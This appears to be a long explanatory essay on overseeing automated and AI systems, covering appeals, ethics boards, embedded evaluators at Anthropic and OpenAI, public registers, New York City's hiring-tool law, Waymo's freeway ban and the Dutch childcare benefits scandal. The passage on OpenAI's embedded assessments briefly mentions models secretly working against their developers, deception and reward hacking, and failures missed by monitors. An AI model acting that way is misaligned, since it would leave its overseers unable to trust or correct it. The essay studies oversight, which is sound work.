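Platforms must engage with the dispute bodies in good faith and pay most of their fees, but they can ignore the bodies' decisions. The Oversight Board's rulings are binding, but its recommendations about Meta's wider rules are not. Neither the dispute bodies nor the Board can force a platform to repair a faulty moderation system.

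### What makes a second look independent

An appeal officer who can see the score of 52 may unintentionally stay close to it, as the Greek teachers did with the first mark. The officer should therefore judge the application before seeing the score or the recruiter's notes, then read them to work out what went wrong.

The officer should also have no stake in the first decision. Recruiters who review their own rejections would have to admit a mistake to reverse one, and a junior colleague might have to contradict a manager.

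Two people from different departments can still miss the same errors. Suppose a recruiter misses half of a hiring tool's wrong rejections, every one of those applicants appeals, and the appeal officer is as good at catching errors as the recruiter. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer catches half of those errors, and a quarter of the wrong rejections remain. If they miss errors for the same reason, such as a belief that career gaps show a lack of commitment, the appeals may correct nothing.

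An outside reviewer is less likely to share the firm's assumptions but also knows less about the work. They might not realise, for instance, that two years away matters for a job that requires recent clinical practice.

### How often appeals succeed

Appeals against content moderation succeed fairly often. According to the European Commission, people in the EU have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms have reversed nearly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Meta's Oversight Board reported that it overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of the about 50 cases it decided in 2023.

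The Board received nearly 400,000 appeals that year and looks for difficult cases that matter to many users, so its figures do not show that it is three times as strict as the platforms' own staff. Its decisions also include some in which Meta had already admitted a mistake after the Board asked about the post. The dispute bodies' figures need care too, because a body may rule for the user by default if the platform fails to supply the post. Such a ruling penalises the platform for not cooperating and does not establish whether the post broke the rules.

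Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the reversal rate would not give the error rate of all decisions, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the others, there will be 1,000 justified appeals and 950 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse about 51% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

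A platform that made four times as many mistakes could produce the same figures. If it wrongly removed 20,000 posts but only 5% of the affected users appealed, it would again receive 1,000 justified appeals. If about 1.2% of the users whose posts were rightly removed also appealed, it would receive 950 unjustified ones. The reversal rate would still be 51%.

Appeals give a minimum error rate. If a perfect reviewer reverses 1,000 of 100,000 decisions on appeal, at least 1% of the 100,000 were wrong. As with user complaints, estimating the remaining errors requires a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

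### Research ethics committees and company ethics boards

Research ethics committees have stronger powers than most system reviewers. US universities and hospitals appoint *institutional review boards* of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Researchers show the board their plans before they begin. The board can demand changes, refuse approval or stop a study already under way. Federal rules forbid the institution's managers from approving a study the board has rejected.

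However, these boards exist to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. A board reviewing a university experiment with the hiring tool could therefore protect the recruiters who tried it without considering what would happen to applicants if thousands of firms bought it. A company that develops such a tool with its own money may not need a board's approval.

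Reviewing a change before it takes effect can prevent harm. In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change.

Company ethics boards can consider a product's wider effects, but most only give advice, and the company chooses the members. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Because the dispute was about membership, it is poor evidence of whether the council's advice would have improved Google's products.

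In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 it announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings, although most of the board had opposed even a limited police trial of such a drone. Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. The board could not forbid the drone, but its members could make their disagreement public and damaging to Axon by resigning, which they could do only once.

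### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have tested advanced AI models for years, often on terms that let the developer control what they published. For example, the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. As of 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

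Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. Otherwise, employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

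Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Only METR has this level of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of these, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

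### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
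- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking.
- *Goodfire* studies the internal workings of models and is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

All four can publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay gives a company time to fix a dangerous fault before attackers learn of it, as is normal practice for security flaws, but it could also postpone an embarrassing report until after a product launch.

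| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, with three stated exceptions | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic cannot block a report, though settling redactions may take time | OpenAI can ask for one |
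| Publication | METR decides what to publish and can criticise the redactions | Assessors write their own reports; extra limits apply to some |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn only about released models, even though a fault in an unreleased one may be more urgent. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company should see them.

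Apollo, by contrast, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This prevents Apollo from publishing a finding based on a misunderstood conversation. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report if no document supports it, though Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm something.

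These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance.

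By early December one of the assessors was complaining too. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He pointed out that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

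Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. That seems likely if Apollo sees only one part of training. Finding no problems in one training run would not rule out problems in another, or in the models that staff use every day.

### What redaction does to a report

In November 2026, METR published two reports about Anthropic that show how much a reviewer can still convey after heavy redaction. The assessment behind them began before the six-person arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

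METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

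In the companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

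Despite the redactions, METR could still publish criticism, but readers could not check whether the criticism was right or too mild. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

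That is a serious argument when the evidence describes how to speed up AI research. It is weaker for other evidence, such as how often a company broke its own safety rules, which would not help a competitor build anything.

### Independence and access

The argument for having reviewers work inside the company is that outside reviewers see only what it thinks to show them. Anthropic found its fourth unauthorised-access incident while gathering files for METR, after its own search had missed it. Employees can also point out problems that reviewers would not know to ask about, which is Von Arx's argument for interviewing them.

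But reviewers who need a company's permission for access have a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any access beyond the original agreement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms Transluce published support much of the criticism.

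Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's daily access is similar, but its authority is weaker. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish.

Money creates a similar problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from inside, and that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, a harsh report would be less likely to cost the evaluator its income, although the company could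 still refuse it access.

Companies worry that an evaluator who works at one lab and later at another could carry secrets between them, even by accident. The Indian Express reports that negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable. Constant observation would be more damaging, because employees are unlikely to speak frankly while a colleague takes notes.

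OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including the technical contact for two of the evaluators who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other staff may now hesitate to volunteer information to assessors.

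More access also does little good if reviewers lack time to use it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they had too little time to check. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

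The balance is easier to strike for simpler systems. An evaluator of the hiring tool could run the date-shifting test if allowed to submit several hundred altered CVs and see the scores. The developer would not have to reveal its code or training data, so it could not easily cite trade secrets to refuse the test or redact the result. But the evaluator would need to be free to choose the test. An auditor who compared results only by sex, race and ethnicity, as New York City's bias audits do, could follow every instruction without examining career gaps.

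## Public oversight: registers, complaints, courts and regulators

An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly marked down cannot order the firm or the developer to do anything. To get the penalty for career gaps removed from outside, she and whoever helps her have to complete a chain of four steps:

1. learn that the firm uses a scoring tool;
2. obtain evidence of what the tool does to people with career gaps;
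3. find a body with power over the firm or the developer;
4. get a change, by order or under pressure.

If one step fails, the later ones rarely happen. She could skip the third step by sending feedback straight to the firm, but then she would depend on its goodwill. Most public oversight tools provide only one or two of the steps.

| Instrument | What it mainly supplies | What it usually lacks |
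|---|---|---|
| Public register | Knowledge that a system exists | Evidence of how it treats people |
| Consultation | Early knowledge and a chance to object | Power to stop the system |
| Incident database | Evidence that a failure keeps happening | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Complaint to an authority | A route to a body with power | Evidence beyond one case |
| Lawsuit | Power, and sometimes access to records | Speed |
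| Press investigation | Evidence and publicity | Power to order anything |
| Regulator | Power, and often the right to demand records | Staff, expertise or willingness to act |

### Public registers

Several governments list the AI systems or algorithms their own agencies use. The UK publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the Netherlands has an Algorithm Register, and US federal agencies publish inventories. A private firm's hiring tool would not normally appear in any of them.

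All three registers have had large gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the public register, though some were still experiments. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government said departments would have to use the standard. In the US, the Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had given some incomplete or inaccurate data.

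The registers have grown since, but that doesn't show how much is missing. Only the Dutch auditors measured that, by asking agencies which systems they had and comparing the answers with the register. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, which a state audit criticised, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or more use of AI.

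A good register entry can tell outsiders a lot about an AI system. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has an entry for a welfare model called Smart Check, which covers the kind of data used to train the model, its 15 data points, the employee check on its output and the city's claim to have analysed it for bias.

### Consultation: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to flag social assistance applications that needed further investigation. Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch benefits system, and the city set out to avoid both bias and secrecy, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score, and left out sensitive details such as nationality and gender.

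The city also consulted its Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Members feared the model would discriminate and doubted it would help people on benefits. They opposed it, but the council could only advise, and the city went on to pilot the model on real applications.

The specialists were also divided. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) introduces an investigation of the project. A longer report from the Center quotes a critic who saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people, while the pilot's manager hoped it would make the system more efficient and less biased.

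In early tests the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this. But MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, found that in the 2023 pilot the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more applications than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that needed investigation.

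The alderman responsible decided to stop the project. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical session on the model and its results, and on 17 April 2024 the council agreed to end the project, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

The welfare recipients were right to worry about discrimination, although nobody could have known in advance which groups the model would disadvantage. The project ended because the city measured the bias in live use, admitted it, and answered to an elected council that could ask questions. The recipients' objection alone had not stopped it. A private firm that held a consultation would have no such council to answer to. It also seems fair to count the harm done by the pilot itself, since some of the people it wrongly flagged were applying for money to live on.

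### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm so that people can find similar cases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from anyone but relies heavily on news stories. It therefore mostly records failures that somebody noticed and a journalist thought worth reporting, and is unlikely to include less visible errors, such as a score of 52 that should have been 67.

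Compulsory reporting gives more complete information. Companies that run driverless cars in California must report crashes, and the state publishes the totals. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counted 572 crashes from January to 19 November 2026, 536 of which involved Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

That is 94% of the crashes, but Waymo has far more cars on the road than its competitors, so this doesn't mean its cars are more dangerous. A fair comparison requires the number of miles each company drove. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while an analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

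A crash count also leaves out near misses. If a driverless car enters a lane where people are repairing the road and hits nobody, the count stays the same.

### Complaints: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to let job applicants and the public oversee hiring tools. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* must meet three main duties:

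- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year;
- post a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates *impact ratios* by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 30% of women and 40% of men get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. US officials often treat anything below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

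Such an audit could easily miss the career-gap penalty. Suppose that 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap, and that half of the applicants without a gap get an interview, compared with a quarter of those with one. Then 42.5% of women and 47.5% of men get an interview. The resulting ratio of 0.89 would look reassuring even though a gap halves an applicant's chances.

The city's rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

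#### How many employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, which brought the totals to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

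The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, which means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

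An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance". Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer's lawyer might well advise against posting, since the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and a published disparity could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

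More audits appeared later. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 by early November 2024 but had great difficulty locating them and extracting the results, partly because the city keeps no central collection.

#### What happened to complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026), citing an audit by the New York State Comptroller.

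The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were unconfirmed, and one company could have several, but differences of opinion can't explain so wide a gap. DCWP had an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office but hadn't used it for these decisions.

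In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to find out why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those two refusals weaken its argument about non-compliance, because an agency that relies on complaints will see little non-compliance, whether or not it exists, if its helpline loses most of them.

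DCWP has since gained more money, more staff and a new research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. A proposed city office would run an online complaint portal.

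Other states are trying different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever an audit found. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants the tool's trade name and the categories of data it analyses, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The trade name may be the most useful part, because applicants can use it to see which of their rejections came from firms with the same software.

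### Lawsuits and press investigations

A court can order a company or government to hand over records and change its behaviour, which most complainants can't do. It can also combine cases. In May 2025 a US judge provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age-discrimination claim against Workday, according to the National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. Joining together lets the applicants share the cost, but they still don't have access to Workday's own bias tests.

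A lawsuit against an AI system can succeed even when the system's workings are kept secret. From 2014 the Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from many databases and pick out possible welfare fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights activists took it to court. The government would not reveal how the risk model worked, so the activists could not show that it discriminated. But the court counted this secrecy against the government. In February 2020 it ruled that the law behind SyRI gave people too little means of checking the system and so violated their right to private life. The ruling came about six years after the system's legal basis was in place.

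Journalists can investigate a system without having been harmed by it, whereas a person who sues must normally show harm. They can also compare many people's cases, read technical documents and have experts examine them. But they can't order a change, and their reports may come too late to influence a decision. The investigation of Smart Check appeared in 2025, after Amsterdam had abandoned the model, so it couldn't have caused that decision. Other cities considering something similar could still learn from the failure, which a less open government might have kept quiet.

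### Regulators: driverless cars and secret AI tests

In two disputes reported in November 2026, a regulator took Waymo's cars off California's freeways within a week of an incident, but the US government refused to release any pages about how it tests advanced AI models.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that a video of the second incident spread widely. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

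The DMV's freeway ban looks less swift when measured from May, after similar incidents led Waymo to pause freeway rides that month. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the fault. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can return to freeways once it shows that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.

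Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. The DMV's decision can be right even if that figure is accurate, because a car with a good average safety record can still endanger road workers if it ignores a closure. Some passengers will probably switch to human-driven cars in the meantime, which also carries risks. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

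The chain was unusually easy to complete because anyone nearby could see where the cars went, police officers were among the witnesses, and the DMV controlled the company's permit. The DMV based its finding of a hazard mainly on the construction zones, so it's hard to say how much the video of the police incident contributed.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House finished a framework for the reviews by early August and kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who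 took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's attempt to obtain the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis for the reviews. Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request in August and sued on 1 September.

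In a reply dated 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records: the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 emails and letters about "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding them included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

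The public knows that the framework exists but can't judge whether the tests are strict, fair or useful. The agencies that would normally help outsiders also hold the documents, so only a court or Congress can force their release.

### Secrecy, delay and who takes part

Some of the government's secrecy is justified. Attackers could learn from a detailed cyberattack test, and they could use a list of firms with early access to a powerful model to choose targets. A White House spokesperson said that even unclassified information need not go to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

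Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* replies that the government could withhold the dangerous details and still publish its criteria and its definition of a covered model. This seems right, since knowing which models need a review probably wouldn't help anyone attack one. Secrecy may also work against the government's own aim. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports concern in the industry that companies that haven't seen the framework may be less willing to volunteer. A judge could settle much of the dispute by reading the seven pages in private and deciding which passages are sensitive.

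Companies have a similar argument for keeping hiring tools secret. If applicants knew exactly how the software scored a CV, some would write theirs to suit it. But if applicants started hiding career gaps after learning that the software penalized them, that would be a reason to remove the penalty.

Delay is harder to answer. The backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and even simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Protect Democracy received its refusal in 84 days, but it had to sue. An AI developer may release several new models while a case about an old one is in court. The DMV avoided this problem because it could impose a restriction first and review Waymo's corrections afterwards. That power suits urgent physical dangers better than a hiring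 penalty, which takes months of data to establish, and it can seriously damage a company if the regulator is wrong.

Critics can also object that the people who take part don't represent everyone affected. An advisory council has a handful of members, and welfare recipients with time for meetings may differ from other recipients. The Cornell students mostly searched employers that hire Cornell graduates, so they learned little about warehouses or restaurants.

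A small group can still raise a valid objection, as Amsterdam's council did, but a government shouldn't assume that everyone else consents because the group's members attended. Amsterdam could have found out what most recipients thought of Smart Check by surveying a random sample of them, including people the city had wrongly investigated before.

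## Gaps between the roles: the Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, although people in all four roles had chances to stop it. The authority's staff built a model that scored applications for risk, and caseworkers checked those with high scores. Courts and an ombudsman reviewed complaints, while journalists and members of parliament asked questions. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on the model. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) reports on an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, into what ministers and senior officials knew.

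### A benefit with no room for mistakes

Since 2005 the Dutch state has reimbursed part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the advance. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

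The office then took an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which it could set parents' benefit to zero if they had not paid their full share of the costs. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €11,000 in a year, the state paid €10,000, and she paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under this approach she would have to repay the full €10,000, while a proportionate rule might have required her to repay about €180.

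Parents whom the office suspected of "intent or gross negligence" also could not get a personal repayment plan. They had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, or about €417 a month in this example. According to Amnesty International, anyone a caseworker had labelled a fraudster was also given the "intent or gross negligence" label, without any check, if they owed more than €3,000. People on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they tended to owe the most.

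The pressure to recover money grew in 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim Dutch benefits. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing mistaken payments. A new team also pursued childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. In these cases the office stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents before investigating them individually.

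### The model and the caseworkers

The benefits office built its risk model in the same year. The finance ministry later explained in a letter to parliament how the model worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month the model compared new applications and changes with these examples and gave each one a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked as many of the highest scorers as they had time for.

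The model's indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff had included nationality partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications. The deputy ombudsman questioned this indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

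The office did not properly examine the practice until late 2019. It found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 made up a larger share of the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit than of applicants in general. The ministry attributes this partly to low earners receiving the highest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. By the time of the examination, the office had dropped the nationality indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

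Caseworkers could see which applications the model had selected for them, but not the scores, the reasons for selection, or which applicants had been left out. Hiding a score can be sensible, since it stops people from simply agreeing with it, but the caseworkers never learned the reasons afterwards. They may also have been more suspicious of these applicants just because the system had selected them.

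If something looked wrong, the caseworker asked for documents. When parents didn't send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. The ministry says existing recipients kept their old payments and waited only for any increase they had requested, but Amnesty International says the immediate effect was a suspension of payments.

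The caseworkers' decisions then became new training examples. If the office lost a parent's document and a caseworker marked the application as incorrect, the model could learn to flag similar parents. The office also added some randomly selected applications, which would have helped to correct for repeatedly checking the same kinds of people, but not for the caseworkers' own mistakes.

### Complaints, courts and parliament

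Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the office had been disproportionately harsh with 232 families. The state secretary who took over that October thought this was an isolated case and that the office had solved the problems or was solving them. He began to doubt this only in March 2019.

The inquiry found that the law did not strictly require the all-or-nothing approach, so the courts could have softened it. But the Council of State, which is also the highest court for these disputes, upheld it until October 2019, 15 years after its advisers had recommended the hardship clause.

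The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) received a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office was recording second nationalities and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. The tax authority denied both in July 2017. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the denial had been partly wrong and incomplete. The data protection authority's investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

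Staff had also searched for nationalities without using the model. In one case, a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawful uses of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

The scandal became public in 2018 through reporting by Trouw and RTL Nieuws. Members of parliament pressed for answers but repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong ones. They set up the inquiry in July 2020, and it questioned ministers and officials under oath that November. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the inquiry reported. The ministry released over 70 documents about the model only in November 2021, after Amnesty International's report and more questions in parliament.

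The office had stopped using the model two years earlier, mainly because the caseworkers who checked its selections had to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. The complaints therefore helped to end the model's use only by taking up staff time.

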